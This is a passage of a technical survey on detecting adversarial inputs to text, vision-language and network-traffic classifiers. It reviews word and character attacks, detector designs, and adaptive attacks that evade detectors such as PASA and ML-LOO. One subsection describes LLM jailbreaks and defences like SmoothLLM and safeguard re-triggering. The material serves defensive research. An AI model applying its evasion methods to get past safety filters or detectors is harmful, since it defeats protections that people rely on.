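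## Experiments on text, prompts and network traffic

Perturbations to an image can be as small as needed, because a pixel value can change by a tiny fraction. A text can only change by a whole character or word, and detectors usually mask or remove whole words. A stability test on text therefore measures the response to a few large changes instead of many small ones.

### Attacks on words and characters

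Word-level attacks replace words with others of similar meaning. TextFooler ranks words by their importance to the classifier and replaces the highest-ranked ones. BERT-Attack uses the language model BERT to choose replacements that fit the context. Both try replacements until the label changes, so the altered text may end up close to the decision boundary, like an image from CW at $\kappa = 0$. But a single word can change the logits a lot, so some altered texts end up well past the boundary.

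The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes DeepWordBug, a character-level attack that first finds the important words and then makes small changes to them. A typical change turns "movie" into "moive". Spell checkers work well against such attacks but don't help against word-level attacks, which use correctly spelled words.

### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a text detector that measures the prediction signal. It replaces each word $w_i$ in turn with a marker for an unknown word and computes the remaining margin of the class $y^*$ that the classifier predicts for the full text:

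$$\mathrm{WDR}(w_i) = Z_{y^*}(x \setminus w_i) - \max_{y \ne y^*} Z_y(x \setminus w_i)$$

Here $x \setminus w_i$ is the text without that word. A negative value means that removing the word changes the label. The table shows the margins for a scathing film review and for an altered version that the classifier labels as positive:

| Word removed | Margin in the original | Margin in the altered version |
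|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst", altered to "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick", altered to "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely", unaltered | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized", unaltered | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either altered word restores the original label. The unaltered words also have much more influence than before. For example, removing "absolutely" lowers the margin by 0.03 in the original but by 3.23 in the altered version.

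The detector sorts the margins and passes them to XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 film reviews from IMDb, half of them altered by PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The detector caught 94% of new PWWS texts, and 96% to 97% of texts from TextFooler and two other word-level attacks not used in training.

It also raised many false alarms. In one test, it caught 95.2% of adversarial texts at an FPR of 10.5%, and a more cautious threshold raised these rates to 98.4% and 17.7%. If one text in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real even at the first threshold. The results were worse on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where the published scores imply an FPR of roughly 36% for PWWS. The prediction for a short review may depend on a single word even when nobody has altered the text, and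 the detector can't easily distinguish such a review from an adversarial one.

These scores measure the margin that remains after removing a word, rather than the change in margin. A text that started with a margin of 0.5 gets a low score even if removing a word hardly changes the margin. The detector therefore combines prediction sensitivity with closeness to the boundary, as attribution-guided masking does for images.

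### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use attributions as well, but they measure a different kind of stability. GPS works on transformer models, which represent each piece of a text as a vector and update these vectors layer by layer. The detector has four steps:

1. It scores every word's importance. In the best version, the score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the word's input vector.
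2. It masks each of the 20 most important words, one at a time.
3. After each mask, it measures how far the text's embedding has moved. The embedding $e$ is the average of the final-layer vectors.
4. It gives the 20 shifts and the 20 importance scores, in their original word order, to a small neural network trained on benign and adversarial texts.

The shift for word $k$ is the cosine distance between the original embedding $e$ and the embedding $\tilde e_k$ with that word masked:

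$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \tilde e_k}{\|e\|_2\,\|\tilde e_k\|_2}$$

GPS thus measures embedding stability. It doesn't measure how far the logits move, nor does it measure attribution sensitivity, because it computes the importance scores only once. This average embedding can move without affecting the prediction, because classifiers of this type normally compute the prediction from a special token at the start of the text, and GPS leaves special tokens out of its average.

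Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDb reviews, Yelp reviews and AG News, a set of news items in four topics. They attacked two transformer classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. This gave 18 combinations, each with 5,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. They kept only altered texts that fooled the classifier, which removes the doubt about failed attacks that affects some of PASA's results. They used a reduced version of BERT-Attack that swaps whole words, because the full search would have taken too long.

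The table gives the average accuracy over the six combinations for each attack:

| Attack | GPS, random words | GPS, words chosen by gradient | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71% | 83% | 81% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 78% | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 83% | 93% | 85% | 85% |

The last two columns show results for rival detectors. GPS averaged 88.5% accuracy, which fits Tuck and Verma's claim of over 85%, but it fell below 85% in five of the 18 combinations. Its lowest accuracy was 75.5%, for BERT-Attack on IMDb reviews with DeBERTa.

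### What random masking shows

Masking moved the embeddings of adversarial texts about twice as far as those of benign ones. When the masked words were chosen by gradient, the average shift was 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for benign ones. These distances correspond to angles of about 13.6 and 9.6 degrees. The ratio of adversarial to benign shift averaged 1.93 across the 18 combinations.

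When the masked words were chosen at random, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.88. An IMDb review may have a couple of hundred words, and an attack often changes only a few of them, so most random masks must fall on unaltered words. An attack therefore seems to make the representation of the whole text less stable, including around words it didn't change. The influence of "absolutely" in the altered film review fits this, although it is a single example.

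In about one in nine experiments, however, the adversarial texts were no less stable than the benign ones. The direction of the difference can therefore reverse in text too, though far less often than in the image experiments. GPS learns the direction from labelled adversarial texts, so it doesn't have to assume one.

Random masking revealed nearly the same average instability but gave lower accuracy in all 18 combinations, by 11 percentage points on average, possibly because an average hides how the shifts are distributed. Twenty shifts with a mean of 0.028 might all be 0.028, or 17 might be a normal 0.014 and three about 0.107, which would point to three suspicious words.

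The random version also lacks the importance scores, because Tuck and Verma set the score of every chosen word to 1. The 11-point gap therefore reflects both the choice of words to mask and the information in the scores. Separating these effects would require running the detector on gradient-chosen words twice, once with only the shifts and once with only the scores. Tuck and Verma report neither test, even in the longer version of the paper.

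*TextShield* (2023) describes a trained detector that uses only the importance of each word to the prediction, not any shifts. It comes closest to a test of the importance scores alone. GPS was more accurate on average, at 88.5% compared with 84.2% for TextShield. This is weak evidence that the shifts help, because TextShield combines several importance methods in a different network, and Tuck and Verma had to rebuild it from its description.

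The longer version, *Assessing Representation Stability for Transformer Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), also tests IG in place of the plain gradient. For TextFooler attacks on AG News with RoBERTa, using 100 points along the path instead of 10 raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.3% and AUC from 0.88 to 0.92. The ranking of the altered words hardly improved, so the gain probably came from more precise importance scores. That would mean the detector uses the scores themselves as well as the shifts.

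Even with 100 points, IG did worse than the plain gradient, which reached 88.7% in the main test of the same combination. IG also wrongly flagged about 27% of benign texts. PASA's use of IG on images therefore doesn't show which attribution method is best for text.

### Finding the altered words

If GPS works by locating altered words, detection should be more accurate when those words are ranked higher. Tuck and Verma measured ranking quality with a score called NDCG, which is 1 if all the altered words are at the top and falls as they move down the ranking. For example, it is about 0.88 if the only two altered words rank first and fourth. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between this score and detection accuracy.

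The correlation was 0.655 for BERT-Attack, 0.517 for TextFooler and −0.103 for DeepWordBug, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.903 on AG News, 0.723 on Yelp and 0.255 on IMDb. Tuck and Verma write that the correlation for word-level attacks is above 0.65, but this is true only of BERT-Attack.

These correlations partly result from the experiment's design. Each attack has 24 data points, from four ways of choosing words on three datasets and two models. One of the four is random choice, which by design ranks altered words poorly. It also gives the detector no useful importance scores, which could lower accuracy even if finding the altered words didn't matter.

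GPS detects DeepWordBug attacks on IMDb almost as well without locating the misspelled words. Random masking was about 93% accurate, compared with 96% to 97% for gradient-guided masking. Perhaps a misspelling breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces that disturb the whole text's representation, but the experiments don't test this.

### The sharpness baseline and unfamiliar attacks

Rui Zheng and colleagues introduced the sharpness detector in 2023. It searches for a small change that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible and measures the increase. Because the correct label isn't available during detection, the detector computes the loss for the predicted class. The score therefore measures how easily that class loses probability, which is a form of prediction sensitivity under a worst-case change.

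It beat gradient-guided GPS in five of the 18 combinations. Four were the BERT-Attack tests on IMDb and Yelp, where it led by up to 7.4 percentage points, and the fifth was TextFooler on Yelp with RoBERTa. GPS had its largest leads on DeepWordBug attacks. The two detectors might therefore catch different texts, but Tuck and Verma don't report the overlap.

GPS also depends more on the attack in its training data. Tuck and Verma measured this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the TPR and the precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. These are the results for detectors trained on one attack and tested on another, using the IMDb and Yelp reviews:

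| Training attack | Test attack | GPS, same attack | GPS, new attack | Sharpness, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.836 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 | 0.839 |

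GPS's F1 fell from 0.943 to 0.649 when it was trained on misspellings and tested on BERT-Attack's word swaps. If half the test texts are adversarial, that is slightly worse than flagging every text, which would give an F1 of 0.667. ML-LOO had the same kind of problem with images when it was trained on CW and tested on FGSM.

Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to training on an attack that is easier to detect than the test attack. The detector may instead have learned the pattern of shifts around misspelled words, which word swaps don't produce. Training on word swaps worked well for detecting misspellings, so a designer who can train on only one attack should prefer a word-level one.

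Tuck and Verma also say that output-based detectors often overfit to particular attacks, citing Mosca and colleagues as an example. The original results don't support this, since that detector was trained only on PWWS and still caught nearly all texts from the other word-level attacks on IMDb reviews. However, it wasn't tested on misspellings, and Tuck and Verma didn't include it in their own tests.

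TextDefense, a 2025 detector by Lujia Shen and colleagues, instead looks for anomalies in attribution scores. According to Tuck and Verma, it flags texts as suspicious based on the dispersion of their word-importance scores, much as ML-LOO uses the spread of leave-one-out scores for images.

### Images given to vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP convert images and phrases into embeddings and score how well they match. To classify an image, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a ship" and picks the closest. An attacker can alter the image so that a wrong phrase matches best.

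Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, detect such images with a separate set of general phrases. For each image, the detector computes a list $s(x)$ of similarities to these phrases. It then applies three weak transformations, chosen from small shifts, mild blur and changes such as contrast, and measures the average change:

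$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{a}\|s(x) - s(a(x))\|_2$$

Here $a(x)$ is a transformed copy of the image. A second number measures how similar the image's own embedding stays after the transformation. The model calculates its class scores from the same embedding, so both numbers are closely related to prediction sensitivity. The detector doesn't use attributions.

These are two of the 43 numbers that the detector passes to a small trained network. The others come mostly from the untransformed image. Some summarise how strongly the image matches seven categories of phrases, some compare its responses to related phrases (the "graph" features), and some measure how far its responses lie from those of clean images (the "residuals").

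The table shows what stability adds for PGD images from CIFAR-10:

| Features | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.947 | 74% |
| Categories and stability | 0.978 | 88% |
| Categories, graph and residuals | 0.972 | 87% |
| All features | 0.987 | 93% |

Adding stability to the category features cut the missed images from 26% to 12%. When the graph and residual features were already included, adding stability cut the misses from 13% to 7%. Stability therefore seems to contain information that the other features lack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test stability alone, and this comparison covers only one dataset, one image encoder and one attack.

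Two of the three image encoders in the wider study were vision transformers. None of the four prediction-only image detectors described earlier had been tested on this type of model. When the detector was trained separately for each attack, its AUC ranged from 0.91 to above 0.99 across 45 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack. When it was trained only on PGD, its AUC on the other four attacks ranged from 0.90 to above 0.99.

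Some of these tests were easy, however. On Tiny ImageNet with one of the vision transformers, the highest class probability alone had a better AUC than the full detector against four of the five attacks, though it did far worse than the full detector on STL-10. A high AUC on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the more complicated measurements are necessary.

Checking stability also takes up much of the detector's running time, because the model must process four versions of each image. The full detector took about 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13 milliseconds without the transformed copies.

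### Jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks only loosely fit the definition of an adversarial input, because the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt and wants a forbidden answer instead of a wrong label. But some jailbreak detectors use the same idea, that an attack which barely succeeds will fail after a small disturbance.

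*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) argues that successful jailbreaks are rare points among many failed ones, so slight changes are enough to make them fail. The method searches for noise that reactivates the model's own safeguards, and the paper reports that the search reliably finds such noise within a fixed budget.

Searching for the noise makes the probe stronger than random changes, but it may also raise the false positive rate. A harmless question about poisons or weapons might already be close to a refusal, and a search could find noise that makes the model refuse it. Showing how well the method separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts therefore also requires running the same search on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

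SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters characters in each, and combines the model's responses into one answer. It was designed to counter jailbreaks that add an adversarial suffix, a string of text at the end of the request. Altering the characters at least halved the attack's success rate at nearly all noise levels tested.

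Combining responses makes the effect stronger. If the noise has a 70% chance of defeating a jailbreak in each copy independently, a system that follows the majority of 11 copies resists the attack about 92% of the time. SmoothLLM is a defence rather than a detector because it returns an answer without deciding whether the prompt was an attack. Disagreement between the copies could serve as a detection score, although a harmless prompt might also get varied answers.

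The survey *SoK* (2025) lists detectors that compare a model's responses across altered versions of a prompt, and puts detectors that examine gradients in a separate category. Gradients are closer to attributions than responses are, but the gradient-based examples in the survey detect patterns typical of jailbreaks and don't measure how an explanation changes under perturbation.

### Network traffic

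Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA on network traffic and measured AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, higher than its average on any of the six image classifiers. This is further evidence that a small number of features doesn't explain the poor MNIST results, because traffic records typically contain only dozens of numbers, far fewer than an MNIST digit.

They caution that the altered records may not be possible in real traffic. Many features depend on each other. If a connection has 10 packets and 1,000 bytes in total, its average packet size has to be 100 bytes. An attack that treats the features as independent might change only the average, to 110, and no real connection could produce that record. PASA may partly be detecting such inconsistencies, which an attacker who has to send real packets would avoid. The two signals were compared only on images, so it is also unclear which one was responsible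 for the high AUCs.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) measures how stable explanations are in intrusion detection, where a classifier separates malicious from harmless network traffic. The malicious records were ordinary network attacks that nobody had altered to mislead the classifier, so they count as benign inputs in adversarial detection. The study shows how much attribution sensitivity can vary without adversarial manipulation, but it doesn't test a detector of adversarial inputs.

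Tolay took 50 malicious and 50 harmless records and slightly changed nine continuous features, such as the traffic rate. He kept only changes that left the label the same and moved the model's confidence by at most 5 percentage points. He then measured the relative L1 change in the SHAP attributions:

| Model | Malicious traffic | Harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.279 | 0.046 |
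| Random forest | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost | 0.242 | 0.135 |

The attributions moved 1.8 to 6 times as much for malicious traffic. But the decision tree's five highest-ranked features were equally stable for both kinds of traffic, and XGBoost's overall feature ranking was slightly more stable for malicious traffic.

The attributions in the XGBoost result may have moved because the prediction did. The SHAP values explain the log-odds, not the probability. A rise in confidence from 95% to 99.99% is within the permitted 5 percentage points, but it changes the log-odds by about 6.3, and by completeness the attributions must change by at least that much in total.

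Because of these differences, a detector that uses attribution sensitivity would probably flag many ordinary network attacks as adversarial inputs if its threshold were set on harmless traffic alone. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class would reduce these false alarms. An adversarial record that disguises an attack as harmless traffic would then be tested against the stricter threshold for harmless records.

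The time needed to compute the second signal also depends heavily on the model. Tolay measured about 0.3 milliseconds per SHAP explanation for XGBoost and 140 milliseconds for the random forest. A test that compares two explanations per record could therefore process about 1,700 records per second with XGBoost but fewer than four with the random forest.

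## Tests against attackers who know the detector

Most published detection rates come from attacks that target only the classifier, so they are a poor guide to how a detector would do against an attacker who knows it is running. Many altered versions of an image can fool the classifier, and an attack such as PGD finds one of them. Suppose that 1% of those versions would also get past the detector. The detector would catch 99% of the images from an attack that picks among them at random, but an attacker who searches for the remaining 1% may succeed every time.

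A detector may also be picking up a trait of one attack algorithm. For example, PGD images tend to lie far inside the wrong class's decision region, but an image near the boundary can be misclassified too. Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs are not. Many of the ten failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Earlier detectors based on prediction stability, such as the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues, lost much of their reported accuracy when later researchers designed attacks to evade them.

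### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A stricter standard uses the worst altered version of each image instead of a typical one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a detector, including the classifier it protects, robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts and correctly labels the original image, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. Requiring it to accept the original rules out a detector that rejects everything.

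Tramèr proved that anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$, without any option to reject. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 always finds an image that the detector accepts, because $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find an image other than $x$, but that image is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. Within that distance, a robust detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the output is correct.

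Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

The classifier may be far too slow to use, since step 2 searches a vast number of images, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that this makes the result useful in practice, because evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and nobody knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier much more robust.

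The theorem gives a quick way to check large claims. If a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the theorem implies a classifier that is robust on 90% of them at 4/255. The best known classifier in 2021 managed about 79% without extra training data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. None of the papers had mentioned this. Such a result doesn't prove a claim false, but the claim deserves as much scepticism as a sudden jump in classifier robustness would. Later tests completely defeated many of the 14 detectors.

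Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label, so it also rejects benign images on which the classifier isn't robust. With the 79% classifier, it would reject or mislabel about 21% of benign images, far more than the 1% to 10% that experimenters usually allow. The proof requires a point midway between the original and the altered image. Such a point always exists for pixel values under the L2 and L-infinity norms, but not if distance is the number of changed words and that number is odd.

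Results for certified detectors, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theorem well. One such detector for CIFAR-10 had a provable error within 3% of the error Tramèr's construction gives when it starts from the best certified classifier.

The check also shows why PASA's results should be read narrowly. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA detected every PGD image at a perturbation limit of 64/255, with a false positive rate of about 2%, and the classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. If PASA detected every misleading image within that limit, not just the ones PGD finds, Tramèr's construction would give a classifier with about 90% accuracy at 32/255. That is eight times the limit at which the best classifier reached 79%.

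### PASA against informed attacks

Bhusal and colleagues don't claim that kind of robustness, but they tested PASA against three attacks that take the detector into account. All three targeted the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Besides fooling the classifier, the first tried to keep the altered image's attribution close to the original's, the second tried to keep the logits close, and the third tried to do both. Each attack fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images.

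| Target besides the classifier | PASA's AUC | Time per image | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 0.98 | 0.065 s | 2.6 |
| Attribution | 0.75 | 26.21 s | 2.8 |
| Logits | 0.76 | 0.32 s | 2.7 |
| Attribution and logits | 0.69 | 28.33 s | 2.7 |

Bhusal and colleagues don't report detection rates for these attacks. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 would mean that PASA catches only about 17% of these adversarial images at an FPR of 5%, compared with about 90% at an AUC of 0.98.

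The starting AUC of 0.98 may be slightly too high. It appears to come from the main test at 32/255, where PGD changed the images by an average L2 distance of 4.8. The images here changed by only 2.6 to 2.8, close to the 2.7 measured for PGD at 16/255. PASA's AUC at that strength was 0.93, so the drop due to the attacker's knowledge may be from 0.93 rather than 0.98.

### What the attacks suggest about overlap

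Targeting the attribution alone lowered the AUC by 0.23, targeting the logits alone lowered it by 0.22, and targeting both lowered it by 0.29. Each single-target attack therefore caused more than three quarters of the combined attack's drop, or at least 70% if the fair starting point is 0.93. This suggests that the two signals tend to fail together. If they failed separately, the detector could still use one to detect most of the images when the other was attacked, and only the combined attack would lower the AUC substantially.

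The result for the logits is more informative. On this network, prediction sensitivity had an AUC of only 0.13 to 0.08 against ordinary PGD, so nearly all of PASA's success came from attribution sensitivity. Disabling prediction sensitivity would therefore have done PASA little harm. The attack that imitates the original logits probably weakened attribution sensitivity too, even though it doesn't compute attributions. If so, the two signals share a weakness, despite their very different AUCs against ordinary PGD.

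This evidence is indirect and comes from one network. Bhusal and colleagues give only the combined AUC for each attack, so it isn't certain which signal failed. The test also didn't include the ImageNet networks, where the signals seemed most likely to complement each other.

They also ran the four other detectors on the images from the combined attack:

| Detector | AUC, ordinary PGD | AUC, combined attack |
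|---|---|---|
| PASA | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| ML-LOO (IG) | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| MagNet | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Noise test | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The AUCs of feature squeezing and the noise test rose on these images, although Bhusal and colleagues write that all the detectors have considerably lower AUCs. Both had been below 0.5, and the attack moved them closer to it. All five scores separate the altered images from benign ones less well than before, as one would expect if the altered images have become more like benign ones. Part of MagNet's fall may simply be due to the smaller changes, since its AUC had already dropped to 0.73 at 16/255.

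### Why 0.69 is not a floor

PASA compares an image with a noisy copy of itself. The attacks made the altered image resemble the original without using noise, so they didn't target the two sensitivities that PASA measures. Imitating the original's logits may make the altered image's response to noise more normal, but only as a side effect. An attack that targeted the sensitivities might well lower the AUC further.

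Bhusal and colleagues discuss how an attack can fail and make a defence look strong. They point out that gradients can pass through both the prediction and the attribution, and that their attacks include both, but this leaves out the probe. They also checked whether ordinary PGD had run for long enough, but they report no such check for the three informed attacks. A better search might succeed where these failed, so 0.69 is at best an upper limit on PASA's AUC against a capable attacker.

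They also present the extra computing time as a difficulty for the attacker. The combined attack takes about 436 times as long as ordinary PGD, but that is still only 28 seconds per image. One graphics card of the kind they used could produce 1,000 images in under eight hours, and an attacker may need only one image. An attacker who finds this too slow can leave out the attributions and lose little effectiveness, since attacking only the logits takes a third of a second and lowers the AUC to 0.76.

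### Can a wrong label come with a normal attribution?

Bhusal and colleagues reply that an attacker's two goals, a wrong label and a benign-looking attribution, conflict. As evidence, they report that the attribution maps of the altered and original images had an intersection over union of only 43%. Intersection over union is the number of pixels highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in at least one. If each map highlights 100 pixels, 43% means they share about 60. An earlier attack on plain gradients, which are easier to manipulate, reached only 50%.

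Completeness gives this some mathematical support, because when a class's logit changes, its attributions must change by at least as much in total. If the right class's logit was 5 higher than the wrong one's before the attack, an attack that switches the label between them must change the attributions for the two classes by at least 5 in total. But a detector that explains only one class has no such guarantee. If the logits for cat and dog go from 5 and 4 to 5 and 6, the label changes to dog, but the attributions for cat can stay the same.

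The bigger problem is that the 43% comes from comparing the altered image with its original, which a detector never sees. An altered image could have a very different attribution from the original's and still respond to noise as a benign image does. It also isn't clear that 43% is low, since random noise alone pushed most of the highest-scoring pixels out of the top group on the benign images that Ghorbani and colleagues tested. This comparison is rough because the networks and the numbers of pixels differ.

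The AUCs are the better test of the reply. The conflict between the two goals may make a perfect imitation difficult, but PASA's AUC still fell to 0.75 under the attack on the attribution, which left more than half of the highlighted area unmatched.

### ML-LOO under full knowledge

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on a CIFAR-10 ResNet against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, including its parameters. They note that papers on detectors often omit this test, and that KD+BU and LID, two of the detectors they compared with ML-LOO, had failed it in earlier work.

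They tested a simple detector that uses the standard deviation of the leave-one-out scores at the output, and two versions of ML-LOO that also use hidden layers. Each detector had an FPR of 5%:

| Detector | Got past the detector | Fooled the classifier | Did both | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 0.31 |
| Output only, standard deviation | 100% | 93% | 93% | 0.43 |
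| ML-LOO, standard deviation | 100% | 52% | 52% | 1.23 |
| ML-LOO, interquartile range | 78% | 58% | 36% | 1.07 |

The output-only detector gave almost no protection. Using the hidden layers made the attack much harder, and the attack failed on 64% of images against the interquartile version. Successful attacks also had to change the image more than three times as much as before, but their L2 distance of 1.07 is still less than the 1.74 that results from changing every pixel value by 8/255.

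The 64% combines the 42% of images that never fooled the classifier with the 22% that fooled it but that the detector caught. The detection rate is therefore 22 of every 58 images that fooled the classifier, or about 38%, compared with 98% for ordinary CW images at the same FPR. The version with the standard deviation flagged none of the images that fooled the classifier in this attack.

The interquartile range may also have done better because the attack on it was weaker. The range isn't a smooth function of the image, so Yang and colleagues had the attack target the standard deviation as a stand-in. The two measures are roughly proportional if the scores follow a normal curve, but may not be otherwise. The attack evaded the detector every time when it could target the detector's measure directly, and 78% of the time when it had to use the stand-in.

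Even the attacks that targeted the score directly probably missed some images that would have fooled the detector. Yang and colleagues mention no limit on how much the attack could change an image. Without a limit, an attacker could in principle turn the image into an ordinary photograph of something else, which the classifier would label as that other thing and the detector would usually accept. The 52% success rate therefore suggests that the search often failed even though a successful image existed.

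ML-LOO looks for attribution anomalies, so its partial resistance doesn't carry over to attribution sensitivity.

### What a convincing test would include

Tramèr points out that detectors lack the evaluation guidelines and shared benchmarks that researchers have developed for robust classifiers. The weaknesses in the PASA and ML-LOO tests suggest some minimum requirements. The attack should target the score that the detector compares with its threshold, including the effect of any random probe. The main result should be the share of images that both fool the classifier and get past the detector at a fixed FPR, because the detection rate can be very low even when the AUC is high. Testers should also increase the permitted change until the attack succeeds almost every time. If it never does, the attack's search is probably flawed. If a detector uses two signals, testers need to attack each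 one separately and both together, and record which signal flagged each image.

Most recent detectors lack results against attackers who know the detector. The detection rates for AEGIS, GPS and the vision-language detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far all come from attacks that targeted only the model. *A Few Large Shifts* is an exception and reports results against detector-aware attacks.
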